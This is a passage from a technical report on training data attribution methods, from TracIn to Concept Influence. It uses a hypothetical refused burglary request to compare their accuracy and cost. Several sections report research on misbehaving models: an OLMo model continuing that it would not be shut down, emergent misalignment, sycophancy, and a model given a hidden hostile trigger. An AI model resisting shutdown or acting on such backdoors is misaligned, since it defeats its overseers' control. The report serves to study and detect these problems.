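| Contribution to the score | +0.5 | −0.3 |

The total is +0.2, so the packing list counts as mild support for the refusal. The late checkpoint alone gives −0.3, which would suggest that the packing list opposed the refusal. The total would also be negative if both checkpoints were weighted equally instead of by learning rate, since the contributions would be +5 and −6. Garima and colleagues found that equal weights gave similar results when they searched for mislabelled images, but equal weights can change the sign of the total when an example's contributions point in opposite directions. For a disputed response, it is safer to look at the contribution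 from each checkpoint as well as the total.

Their experiments also showed that the choice of checkpoint matters. In an image classifier, an early checkpoint was better for finding mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one for finding mislabelled trucks, probably because the model learned these classes at different times. In the digit classifier, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full TracIn scores better than the last checkpoint. By the end of training the gradients are small, so the scores are noisy. Garima and colleagues recommend choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that using only selected checkpoints may still make the estimates less accurate.

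The checkpoint formula can also be read as an estimate of the effect an example would have had if the model had trained on it at each checkpoint. It can therefore score text that was never in the training data. If a model trains on a document only once, as it may in pretraining, most of the terms in the sum describe training steps that never happened.

### What TracIn leaves out

Later training can undo or redirect the effect of an earlier step. Suppose a model has one parameter and its training loss has constant curvature *h*. If training on *z* shifts the parameter, each later step of gradient descent with learning rate *η* multiplies the shift by 1 − *ηh*. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each step keeps 80% of the shift, and about 11% remains after ten steps. With a curvature of 0.1, about 90% remains after ten steps. TracIn counts the whole shift in both cases. In a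 network with many parameters, the curvature can also spread the shift from one parameter to others.

*dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared attribution methods on several small models. For neural networks, every method tested, including TracInCP and influence functions, did about as well as random guessing at predicting leave-one-out effects. TracInCP did better than random at predicting the effect of removing random subsets and at finding mislabelled examples. The latter was also the main test in the 2020 TracIn paper, for which Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in a set of small photographs, then ranked the images by how much each one affected its own loss. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for the alternatives. This is useful for cleaning data, but it doesn't test whether TracIn can explain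 a response to a new input.

TracIn also assumes plain gradient descent, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* calls unrealistic. Most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which keep a running average of recent gradients and divide each parameter's update by an estimate of how large its gradients usually are. A parameter with small gradients can therefore move as far as one with large gradients. Suppose the gradient of the loss on *z* is (−4, −0.1) and the gradient of *f* is (1, −3). Plain gradient descent would raise *f*, because the first parameter moves 40 times as far as the second. If 4 and 0.1 are typical gradient sizes for the two parameters, Adam would move both by about the same amount and lower *f*, so TracIn would give the example's influence the wrong sign.

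Another problem is that training examples with very large gradients can score strongly for many different test examples. Garima and colleagues left misclassified training examples, which had high losses, out of some of their lists for this reason. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) likewise reports that gradient methods can overestimate the influence of outliers. One remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only the directions are compared. But an example with a large gradient can also be a real cause of the response. If mislabelled examples taught a model to comply with harmful requests, leaving out every example with a high loss might remove the ones that explain the response.

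### LESS: allowing for Adam and low-rank fine-tuning

Xia and colleagues introduced LESS in 2024 to choose data for instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests and answers. LESS replaces the training example's gradient with the update that Adam would make from it, which corrects for the scaling shown in the previous example. To save computation, it uses low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them, so LESS needs gradients only for those matrices.

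LESS takes examples of a task the developer wants the model to do well and finds the training examples whose updates would help most. To study the burglary refusal, one could use the refusal as the target. However, *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes LESS as a single-step method. It corrects the direction of each step but, like TracIn, does not track how later training changes that step's effect.

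The omission seems to hurt results. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues applied a method that differentiates through all of training to the same data-selection task. Their method chose better data for Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, than existing selection methods did. This comparison is about which data improve a model, so it is only indirect evidence about explaining one response.

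### SOURCE: carrying an effect to the end of training

In 2019, Hara and colleagues derived a formula that includes later steps. If removing *z* from step *s* shifts the parameters, the shift passes through every remaining step before it affects the finished model. The resulting change in *f* is approximately

*η*ₛ ∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *P* ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*ₛ)

where *θ* stands for the finished parameters and *P* is the product of (*I* − *η*ₜ*H*ₜ) over all the later steps. Each factor does what 1 − *ηh* did in the one-parameter case. TracIn has no such product, and it uses the gradient of *f* at the time of the step instead of at the end. It therefore estimates how much *f* changed at that step, while Hara and colleagues estimate how much the step still matters when training is over. Researchers call this approach unrolling.

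*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents SOURCE, which needs only a few checkpoints, whereas exact unrolling needs every intermediate model. SOURCE divides the run into segments and assumes that the gradients and curvature within each segment keep the same statistical pattern and vary independently, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains. In the one-parameter case, a segment of 100 steps would then need only one calculation, (1 − *ηh*)¹⁰⁰, instead of 100. The result resembles an influence function for each segment.

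SOURCE can account for the optimiser, changes in the learning rate and when an example appeared in training, so it suits models trained in several stages. If a pretraining document shifted the parameters in directions that later training barely changed, its effect could survive fine-tuning. In other directions, fine-tuning may soon have reversed the shift. A method based only on the region around the final parameters can't distinguish these cases. But SOURCE assumes that training is uniform within each segment, so it would probably miss an abrupt change within one.

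### MAGIC: differentiating through the whole run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids these approximations by computing the derivative exactly. As with influence functions, an example's attribution score is the derivative of the finished model's *f* with respect to the example's weight in training.

The computation runs backwards through training, starting with the gradient of *f* with respect to the final parameters. At the last training step, it calculates how the weight of each example in that batch affected *f* through that step, then converts the gradient into one for the model's state just before the step. It repeats this for each earlier step until it reaches the start of the run. The calculation accounts for the optimiser, because the model's state includes Adam's running averages, and also for the curvature and all the later steps. Each training example's score is the sum of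 its contributions.

Working backwards still requires the intermediate models. The REPLAY algorithm, from the 2025 work by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, saves only a few checkpoints. According to *GUILD* (2026), a paper on collecting data for imitation learning, REPLAY rebuilds any other intermediate model by rerunning the training steps from the nearest earlier checkpoint.

Ilyas and Engstrom measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They removed random subsets of the training data, retrained the model each time, and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses on a test example, where 1 is a perfect ranking. When they removed 1% of the data, MAGIC scored 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B with instruction tuning, it scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's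 predicted losses were also about the right size, unlike those of the other methods.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) measured MAGIC again in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. MAGIC scored lower on their image classifier, at 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. On a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 short passages, it scored above 0.99 in both cases. MAGIC computes the slope exactly but still extends it in a straight line, so its predictions tend to get worse as more data is removed.

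These tests removed examples at random. Removing every refusal from a training set would be a much more concentrated change, even if refusals made up only 1% of the data, and it might push the model well outside the range where a linear approximation works. The high scores are therefore good evidence about small, mixed changes to the data, but weaker evidence about removing every example of one behaviour.

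MAGIC also needs a training run that can be repeated exactly, with the same starting parameters and the same order of data. It then predicts how one specific model would have changed, instead of averaging over the models that training might have produced, which is the right target when the dispute concerns that model's response. The run must also be smooth, meaning that a small change to the weights of the examples doesn't change the derivative sharply. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and making them so can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but the scores then don't cover the data from those steps.

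This is a serious obstacle for an existing model. If its developer did not record the training run in enough detail, or if the run was not smooth, someone would have to train a new model with a suitable procedure, and the new model might not give the disputed response.

### The cost of explaining one response

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for each measured quantity, and each pass takes about three to five times as much computation as the training itself. For one test image, Ilyas and Engstrom needed 15 minutes on one A100 (a processor commonly used for AI). Influence functions with EK-FAC took at least 20 times as long for the same image, but their running time stays roughly constant as the number of queries grows, while MAGIC's rises in proportion.

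This much compute may be acceptable for a single disputed response. For preference training on Xiao and Aranguri's data, MAGIC would take about as much compute as three to five training runs and would score every pair, whereas leave-one-out retraining needs a run for each pair. The developer could then check the prediction with one more run that leaves out the highest-scoring pairs. This would be reasonable for a serious incident. Applying MAGIC to all of pretraining would take several times the compute of pretraining itself to explain one answer, and few developers would do that.

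A response contrast needs only one backward pass. Chen and colleagues point out that, because differentiation is linear, one pass can handle any weighted sum of measured quantities, such as the log-probability of the refusal minus that of the burglary guide. Scoring the refusal and the guide separately would take two passes.

Explaining the average contrast over 100 versions of the burglary request also takes only one pass, while explaining each version separately takes 100. With MAGIC, a question about a class of inputs can therefore take as little computation as a question about one response. Sharing passes between separate queries reduces accuracy, however. When Chen and colleagues used 100 passes to estimate scores for 500 queries, their best method had an LDS of about 0.55 for the language model, compared with more than 0.99 when every query had its own pass.

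### How large the errors are

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* mainly measures the errors in methods that follow the training run. Deng and colleagues removed one example from a single training step, repeated the remaining steps exactly, and recorded how the loss on test examples changed. They compared these changes with those predicted by an efficient version of the 2019 formula.

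They divide the errors into three kinds. Some arise because the formula doesn't match the training procedure, for example by assuming the wrong optimiser. Others come from approximations in the formula, mainly treating each effect as linear. The rest come from the hardware, such as rounding, and were small.

The most important mismatch was the wrong optimiser. To correct it, Deng and colleagues derived AdamW-influence, which tracks how removing an example changes both the parameters and AdamW's two running averages. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects for models trained with AdamW.

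| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | AdamW-influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small digit classifier | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small digit classifier | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional digit classifier | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional digit classifier | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
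| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction helped in every case, and it roughly doubled the correlation for the two language models. When Deng and colleagues trained the digit classifiers with plain gradient descent instead, the older formula did better, so the benefit comes from matching the formula to the optimiser. The largest relative gain was 500%, for the convolutional classifier at the higher learning rate, but the corrected scores were still close to useless.

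Once the optimiser matched, nearly all the remaining error came from estimating how the parameters would change. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left after the model saw the example. Deng and colleagues attribute it to the straight-line approximation. But their method also approximates the curvature and, for larger models, follows only a random selection of parameters, and these shortcuts may cause some of the error. MAGIC also uses a straight-line approximation and scored much higher, but on a different test, and the 2026 study did not include it.

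The Llama results are the most relevant to chat models, and they give reason for caution. The model trained on only 512 examples, in 64 steps, and the correlation reached 0.67 only at the lowest learning rate. Fine-tuning runs usually have many more steps, so errors can build up further.

Besides matching the optimiser, Deng and colleagues derived an estimate of each example's error that needs no retraining and can flag unreliable scores. In the digit classifiers, its rank correlation with the true error in the predicted parameters was between 0.83 and 0.89. An investigator could use the estimate to decide which high-scoring examples to test by retraining.

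Their other remedy is to predict only a few steps ahead. When they used the scores to choose training data for the small digit classifier, predicting 5 steps ahead worked best at a learning rate of 0.01, and 25 steps at 0.0001. This works for choosing data during training, but it can't explain a finished model's response to the burglary request, since the relevant examples may have been used thousands of steps earlier. Scores for examples from the last part of a run should still be more reliable than scores for earlier ones. Preference training usually comes late, so its examples are probably easier to assess this way than pretraining documents.

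## Datamodels and TRAK: learning the effect from models trained on subsets

Influence functions, TracIn and MAGIC all calculate an example's effect from gradients, while a datamodel learns it from experiments. Researchers train many models on different random subsets of the training data, then work out which examples tended to be present when the response changed. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and tested it on image classifiers.

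### Fitting a datamodel

For one input, the procedure is:

1. Draw a random subset of the training set, for example half of it.
2. Train a model on that subset from scratch.
3. Give the model the input and record the measured quantity.
4. Repeat this many times, then fit a formula that predicts the measured quantity from the list of examples in the subset.

The formula is a weighted sum:

*g*(*S*) = *w*₀ + Σ *w*ᵢ, summed over the examples *i* in subset *S*

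The weight *w*ᵢ is the attribution score of example *i*. The formula ignores what the examples contain and uses only whether each one was present. To find the weights, Ilyas and colleagues minimise

average of (*g*(*S*ⱼ) − *f*ⱼ)² + *κ* Σ |*w*ᵢ|

where *f*ⱼ is the value recorded from the model trained on subset *S*ⱼ. The last term is a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero, because a prediction probably depends on only a small part of the data. Without it, the weights fit noise. A fit to 300,000 models with no penalty predicted new subsets worse than a fit to 10,000 models with a well-chosen one.

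The main tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. The researchers measured the margin, which is the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong class. The margin resembles the response contrast, since both compare an answer with its rival. Each classifier took only 17 seconds to train, so the researchers could train 300,000 of them on random halves of the data and 1.5 million on random tenths. They reused the same models for every image they wanted to explain.

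To test the fit, they drew new subsets, trained 100 classifiers on each, and compared the average margin with the datamodel's prediction. The correlation across many images was above 0.99. Pooling the images raises the correlation, because some are easy whichever half of the data a classifier sees. But the predictions also closely followed the measured margins for the individual images they plotted.

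### Sets of examples and chance in training

Because the formula is a sum, the predicted effect of removing a set of examples is minus the sum of their weights. Ilyas and colleagues checked such predictions by retraining without sets of 10 to 1,280 images, chosen in several ways, including by influence and TracIn scores. This was a harder test than the first because the removed sets were not random. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a set of satellite photographs.

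"Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data" also searched for a small set of training images whose removal would make retrained classifiers get a given test image wrong. For about half of the 300 test images tried, removing 250 or fewer training images was enough. For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough, whereas the best alternative method would have needed to remove more than 600. These set sizes were estimated, and retraining confirmed over 90% of the estimates.

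For the burglary request, the training examples could be preference pairs and the measured quantity the response contrast between the refusal and the guide. The weights would then estimate the group effect of any set of pairs on the odds of the refusal versus the guide.

A datamodel also averages over the randomness in training, since each model has its own starting parameters and data order. It describes what models trained this way tend to do. If the burglary guide appeared only because of one model's starting parameters, a datamodel would not explain it.

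Researchers can also check a datamodel on an unusual request, such as the burglary request, by leaving some of the trained models out when fitting it and comparing its predictions with those models' responses.

### What a weighted sum cannot represent

In a weighted sum, removing an example has the same effect whatever else is in the training data, but real examples can substitute for each other. Suppose ten refusals are interchangeable, so that the response contrast is 2 if the model trained on at least one of them and −2 if it trained on none. Removing all ten would lower the contrast by 4. With many models and no penalty, each refusal's weight is approximately the average contrast of the models that trained on it minus the average of those that didn't. This weight depends heavily on subset size.

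| Share of the data in each subset | Weight of each refusal | Predicted fall if all ten go | Actual fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.55 | 15.5 | 4 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 5.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.008 | 0.08 | 4 |

When each model is trained on a random half of the data, nearly every model has trained on at least one of the ten refusals, so the datamodel gives them almost no weight. When each is trained on a random tenth, about a third of the models have trained on none, and the datamodel assigns each refusal much of the difference between those models and the rest. Ilyas and colleagues noticed the same tendency with images. They suggest small subsets for effects that come from large groups of examples, and large subsets for effects that come from a few.

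A larger group makes the problem worse. If the training data contain 1,000 refusals, a random half of the data will nearly always include between 450 and 550 of them. None of the models would be trained without refusals, so the datamodel would have to extrapolate to that case, and only retraining without all 1,000 could check its prediction.

An example's effect can also depend on which other examples are in the training set. A recipe that keeps to a word limit might push the model towards writing the burglary guide only if the training set contains few refusals. A weighted sum has no term for such combinations, which matter most when two behaviours compete. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that they had little reason to expect a linear formula to work as well as it did.

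### TRAK: a cheaper estimate

Nobody can train 300,000 language models of a useful size to explain a response. The subset models could be much smaller, if data affect small and large models in similar ways. Park and colleagues instead reduce the number of models. Their method, TRAK, treats the trained network as a simple model for which a good leave-one-out formula exists.

The first step is to linearise the model. Near the finished parameters *θ*\*, the measured quantity for an example *z* is approximately

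*f*(*z*, *θ*) ≈ *f*(*z*, *θ*\*) + ∇*f*(*z*, *θ*\*) · (*θ* − *θ*\*)

This is a linear function of the parameters, with the gradient as its coefficients. If each example is replaced by its gradient, training the network becomes logistic regression, a standard statistical model for predicting one of two outcomes. Since 1981, statisticians have had an accurate way to estimate the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression.

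The gradients are as long as the list of parameters, so TRAK multiplies each one by a random matrix that shortens it to a few thousand numbers. Random projections of this kind approximately preserve dot products between gradients, which are what the formula needs. The score of training example *i* for a query is then

*φ*(query)ᵀ (*Φ*ᵀ*Φ*)⁻¹ *φ*ᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢ)

where *φ* is a shortened gradient, *Φ* stacks the shortened gradients of all the training examples, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer on example *i*. The formula has the same shape as an influence function, and Park and colleagues note that one can also derive it from the Gauss-Newton approximation. But with gradients of 4,000 numbers, the matrix to invert has only 16 million entries.

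TRAK then averages the scores over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, to reduce the effect of chance in training. Using subsets also helps with duplicated examples. An optional last step sets small scores to zero, which helped in tasks with many classes but not with two.

In image classification and in judging whether a sentence answers a question, TRAK predicted the results of retraining about as well as datamodels did, but used at least 100 times less computation. TRAK scores from 100 models were also about as good as datamodels from 50,000 models at finding small sets of images whose removal changes a prediction. However, the two methods ranked training images differently on CIFAR-10, where the rank correlation between their scores was only 0.26. For TracIn and influence functions, the correlation with datamodel scores was close to zero.

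For language models, TRAK measures the log-odds of each correct token, summed over the tokens. This compares each correct token with all the alternatives together, so it would not specifically compare the refusal with the burglary guide. That would require replacing the summed log-odds with the response contrast.

### Removing the passages behind a fact

Park and colleagues tested TRAK on mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on short passages labelled with the facts each passage states, then selected questions that the model could answer only after fine-tuning. The task was to find the passages that state each answer.

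They scored each method by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct passage always comes first in the list and 0.5 if it always comes second. BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model, scored 0.77, while TRAK scored 0.42 and TracIn 0.09.

They then took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, removed the passages picked for them, and fine-tuned again. Removing the passages that TRAK picked reduced accuracy by 34%, compared with 10% for those that keyword search picked and only 12% for the labelled passages that state the answers.

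Park and colleagues offer several explanations. The labels may have missed some passages. The model may also combine facts. For example, it could learn separately that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt, then place the pyramid in Egypt. It may also learn from the form of a sentence, so a passage that describes a person from Bulgaria as Bulgarian could help it describe a person from Korea as Korean.

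The retraining makes this result better evidence than a plausible-looking list, and the result agrees with Chang and colleagues' later findings on factual answers. But the accuracy figures are averages over the 50 questions, so they don't show that TRAK found the right passages for any particular question.

### The linear datamodeling score

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues had adapted from the datamodel test to evaluate any attribution method. The method's prediction for each random subset is the sum of its scores for the examples in that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the values measured after retraining on the subsets, usually averaged over many queries. For TRAK, Park and colleagues drew 100 random halves of the data and averaged the results of five models trained on each.

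Suppose there are only four training examples, and a method scores how much each one supports refusing the burglary request. The forged-prescription refusal gets +0.5, a refusal to write a phishing email +0.3, the bread recipe −0.1 and the packing list −0.4. Five models each train on two of the examples.

| Training subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured response contrast | Measured rank |
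| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prescription, phishing | 0.8 | 1 | 2.6 | 2 |
| Prescription, recipe | 0.4 | 2 | 0.9 | 4 |
| Phishing, recipe | 0.2 | 3 | 3.1 | 1 |
| Phishing, packing list | −0.1 | 4 | −0.7 | 5 |
| Recipe, packing list | −0.5 | 5 | 1.4 | 3 |

The rank differences are 1, 2, 2, 1 and 2, and their squares add up to 14. The rank correlation for five subsets is therefore 1 − 6 × 14/(5 × 24) = 0.3.

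TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-10 was also between about 0.3 and 0.36 in its better configurations. In the invented example, the scores put six of the ten pairs of subsets in the right order. With many subsets and a roughly bell-shaped distribution of values, an LDS of 0.3 likewise means ordering about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

The scores contain some information about what retraining would do, which can be enough to choose examples for a retraining test. TRAK has found small sets of examples that change a prediction, so scores with a modest LDS can still produce a useful shortlist. Scores can also support a claim about a class of inputs. If the same training examples rank highly for 100 versions of the burglary request, averaging the scores will cancel the errors that differ between versions, but not the errors that all the versions share.

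An LDS of 0.3 is much too low to show that a particular example drove a particular response. The LDS also doesn't show which response a model would favour, because it uses only ranks. In the table, the model trained on neither refusal had the lowest prediction but still favoured refusing, while a model trained on a refusal favoured the guide.

If the average LDS is 0.3, the LDS for the response in dispute may be higher or lower. One can compute it for that response alone, but with 100 subsets the result would be uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction. LDS values from different tests also aren't comparable. MAGIC's 0.97 came from removing 1% of the data and repeating the same training run, while TRAK's tests removed half the data and averaged over random seeds.

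### STRIDE: simulating the subsets

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, keep the datamodel's regression but replace the retrained models with simulated ones. They assign each training example to several random subsets. For each subset *k*, they learn a small correction to the next-token scores of a single frozen model:

corrected scores = original scores + *B*(*h*) *a*ₖ

Here *h* is the model's internal activity on the input, *B* is a small network shared by all subsets, and *a*ₖ is a matrix specific to subset *k*. They train the corrections to make the subset's text more likely while leaving predictions on other text almost unchanged. They also penalise corrections whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. To explain a response, they apply each correction in turn, record the change in loss, and find the scores with the same kind of penalised regression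 that datamodels use.

Fitting the corrections involves no retraining, although Dagli and colleagues describe them as mimicking retrained models. Each correction imitates extra training on a subset, which may differ from leaving the subset out. The fitting also penalizes effects that don't add up, which makes the simulated effects fit a weighted sum whether or not the real ones do.

They tested STRIDE with 500 queries on four language models pretrained on 2.7 to 18.2 billion tokens. The table gives the average LDS for the smallest and largest models, and the running time for the largest.

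| Method | LDS, 286 million parameters | LDS, 1.38 billion parameters | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.167 | 9.9 |
| AirRep (embeddings trained to predict data effects) | 0.141 | not feasible | 116.1 |
| LoGRA (influence functions with compressed gradients) | 0.113 | 0.114 | 52.3 |
| GTE (general-purpose text embeddings) | 0.101 | 0.128 | 3.0 |
| TF-IDF (keyword search) | 0.084 | 0.089 | 8.3 |

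STRIDE was about 12 times as fast as AirRep and 5 times as fast as LoGRA, although the researchers extrapolated the other two methods' times from partial runs. STRIDE also had the highest LDS at every size, but all the values were low. With an LDS of 0.167, it would put about 55% of pairs of subsets in the right order. Text embeddings, which don't use the model, had an LDS fairly close to STRIDE's and took less than a third of the time.

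On fine-tuning data, STRIDE had the best LDS on two of four datasets (0.24 and 0.16), and AirRep was better on the other two. SafeRLHF, a collection of safety-related prompts and responses, is the closest of the four to the burglary case. STRIDE scored 0.40 on it and AirRep scored 0.46. However, that test used only five subsets, and the others used 100, so the higher scores are not strong evidence that attribution works better for refusals.

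STRIDE's speed depends on the assumption that few examples matter for any one response. In its largest setting, it uses 1,000 subsets to score about 11.4 million examples, and the supporting calculation assumes that only about 50 examples have an effect. Dagli and colleagues report that influence was concentrated in a small fraction of examples in their data. But Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread widely in a larger model, where the top 1% of sequences never supplied much more than half of the positive influence. In STRIDE's largest setting, 1% would be 114,000 examples. If thousands of refusals each contribute a little, 1,000 measurements can't separate their effects.

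Dagli and colleagues also warn that adding up effects may fail under extreme changes in the kind of data, and they have not extended STRIDE to reinforcement learning. One of their examples shows how hard it is to judge a single result. They gave OLMo 2 7B the opening "When humans try to shut me down, I will", and it continued defiantly that it would not be shut down or silenced. STRIDE traced this to legal guidance for federal contractors on preparing for a US government shutdown. The guidance may have made the response more likely, or STRIDE may have picked it up because of the word "shutdown", and only retraining the model without the guidance could show which.

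## Attributing an internal feature or rule instead of a single output

Any method that measures the log-probability of one response can score an example highly because of a shared word, as STRIDE may have done with "shutdown". Every token counts towards the log-probability, so an example can score highly by making the response's topic or wording more likely, even if it has little to do with the behaviour. If the burglary refusal ends by suggesting a locksmith, articles about locksmiths may score higher than refusals to help with other crimes. Those scores could be accurate, because the articles may make that sentence more likely, but they wouldn't explain why the model refused. The response contrast only partly solves this, because the refusal and the guide differ in wording as well as in behaviour.

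In *Concept Influence* (2026), Kowal, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary and extreme opinions, then asked it how to take revenge on someone. The model recommended violence, but its answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Influence functions traced the answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. When the researchers traced an internal signal for "evil" instead of the answer, the top groups were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The second list looks more relevant, and the researchers also tested both methods by retraining.

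### Choosing what to measure

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. A direction is a fixed list of the same length, and its dot product with the activations measures how strongly they point that way. Researchers look for directions that correspond to a concept, such as refusal or flattery. They can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates activations with the concept from activations without it, or subtract the average activations of one group from those of the other. They can also train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features out of thousands. Many of these features correspond to a describable kind of content.

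A probe and a difference of means can give different directions for the same concept. Suppose the activations are two numbers. Refusing raises the first by 1 and doesn't change the second, while a longer prompt raises both equally. If the prompts the model refuses and the prompts it answers are similar in length, the difference of means is (1, 0). The best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels the effect of length. A training example that lowers only the second number would raise the probe's reading, even though refusing doesn't affect that number. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains this distinction and tentatively favours the difference of means for specifying a concept.

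A sparse autoencoder may not find the same features if it is trained a second time. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), features recur more reliably when the autoencoder trains on more activations, but an autoencoder can work well even if its features don't recur. If a feature appears in only one run, its attribution scores may depend more on the autoencoder than on the model.

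### Concept Influence

Once they have chosen a direction *v*, Kowal and colleagues use it to define a new measured quantity:

*f*ᵥ(*x*, *θ*) = *v* · *a*(*x*, *θ*)

Here *a*(*x*, *θ*) is one layer's activations on the text *x*. The rest of the formula is the usual influence function with *f*ᵥ in place of *f*, so a positive influence means that giving a training example more weight strengthens the concept. Kowal and colleagues omit the minus sign from this version. They approximate the curvature with EK-FAC, as Grosse and colleagues did, but count influence through the attention layers instead of the multilayer perceptron layers.

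The text *x* still matters, because the gradient of *f*ᵥ depends on it. For the burglary case, *x* could be the request followed by the refusal, and *v* could be a direction for refusing. The forged-prescription refusal would have a positive influence if giving it extra weight in training moved the activations on this text further towards refusing. Articles about locksmiths would score highly only if they had the same effect.

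Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated requests. This is a good test for novel inputs, since insecure code contains nothing like an answer about revenge. They used datasets of extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. After fine-tuning, they selected the responses that another language model rated most "evil" and scored the training examples for their influence on the evil direction in those responses. They then removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples, fine-tuned again and measured how evil the new model's answers were.

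For this trait in Qwen2.5-7B, filtering by Concept Influence worked better than filtering by influence functions on all four datasets. On insecure code, a small top-scoring subset produced an evil score of about 10%, compared with about 1% for the full dataset. The direction-based methods also did better than influence functions in most cases for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and on Llama 3.1 8B.

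The judge's score is an average over many answers, so these results support claims about a class of responses, not about any one answer. A direction can also be active without controlling what the model does. For example, the supposed refusal direction might only indicate that a request mentions a crime, and training examples that strengthen it might not change how likely the model is to refuse.

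The method also requires someone to know which concept to look for, although a small experiment by Kowal and colleagues suggests a way around this. They trained a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to produce hostile text whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They then compared features from before and after this training to find new ones, without using the trigger or the hostile text. Influence on the best set of new features separated the hostile training examples from the clean ones with an average precision of about 0.95, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

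### Faster versions and their limits

Concept Influence takes as long to compute as an ordinary influence function. Kowal and colleagues show that two much faster methods follow from it if one makes a series of simplifications:

1. Ignore the curvature by replacing *H* with the identity matrix. The score is then a dot product of two gradients, as in TracIn with one checkpoint.
2. Rewrite this dot product as −*v*ᵀ*Mg*. Here *g* is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations on the training example, and *M* describes how a parameter change that alters those activations also alters the activations on *x*. Then replace *M* with the identity matrix too, which leaves −*v* · *g*.
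3. Replace −*g* with the activations on the training response minus the activations on the response that the model would have written itself. This gives a method called Projection Difference.
4. Leave out the model's own response. This gives Vector Filter, which measures only how strongly the training response points in direction *v*.

The third and fourth steps can produce different rankings. Suppose *v* is a direction for refusing, and a developer is about to fine-tune a model on two refusals. The table gives invented values of *v* · *a*.

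| Training example | Training response (Vector Filter) | Model's own response | Projection Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal to explain how to forge a prescription | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| Refusal to write a phishing email | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Vector Filter ranks the forged-prescription refusal first, but the model already refuses that request, so training on it would probably change little. Projection Difference ranks the phishing refusal first because the model would have complied with that request.

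The second step matters most for explaining a single response. *M* was the only remaining part of the formula that depended on *x*, so without it, a training example gets the same score whatever the user asks. Both fast methods can rank training data for a concept, but neither can explain why the model refused one request and not another. Xiao and Aranguri take a related approach, ranking preference pairs by activation differences.

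Kowal and colleagues timed all four methods on 1,000 training examples:

| Method | Seconds | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence functions | 1,161 | – |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 1.0 times |
| Projection Difference | 142 | 8.2 times |
| Vector Filter | 57 | 20.4 times |

In a shorter summary of the work, Kowal and colleagues report a speed-up of over 20 times for both fast methods, but their timings support this only for Vector Filter. The timings exclude fitting the curvature, and including it would make both speed-ups larger.

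The fast methods did well when the fine-tuning data resembled the test questions. For sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B, Projection Difference was the best method on the opinions and medical datasets. The fast methods' accuracy fell sharply under distribution shift, when the training data and test questions came from different domains. On the maths dataset, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and Projection Difference was less reliable than the gradient-based methods. This is probably because a wrong sum shows no sign of evil, even if training on it makes the model behave worse elsewhere. The burglary case could have the same problem, because a packing list limited to 50 words might make the burglary guide more likely but contains no sign of harmful compliance for a fast method to detect.

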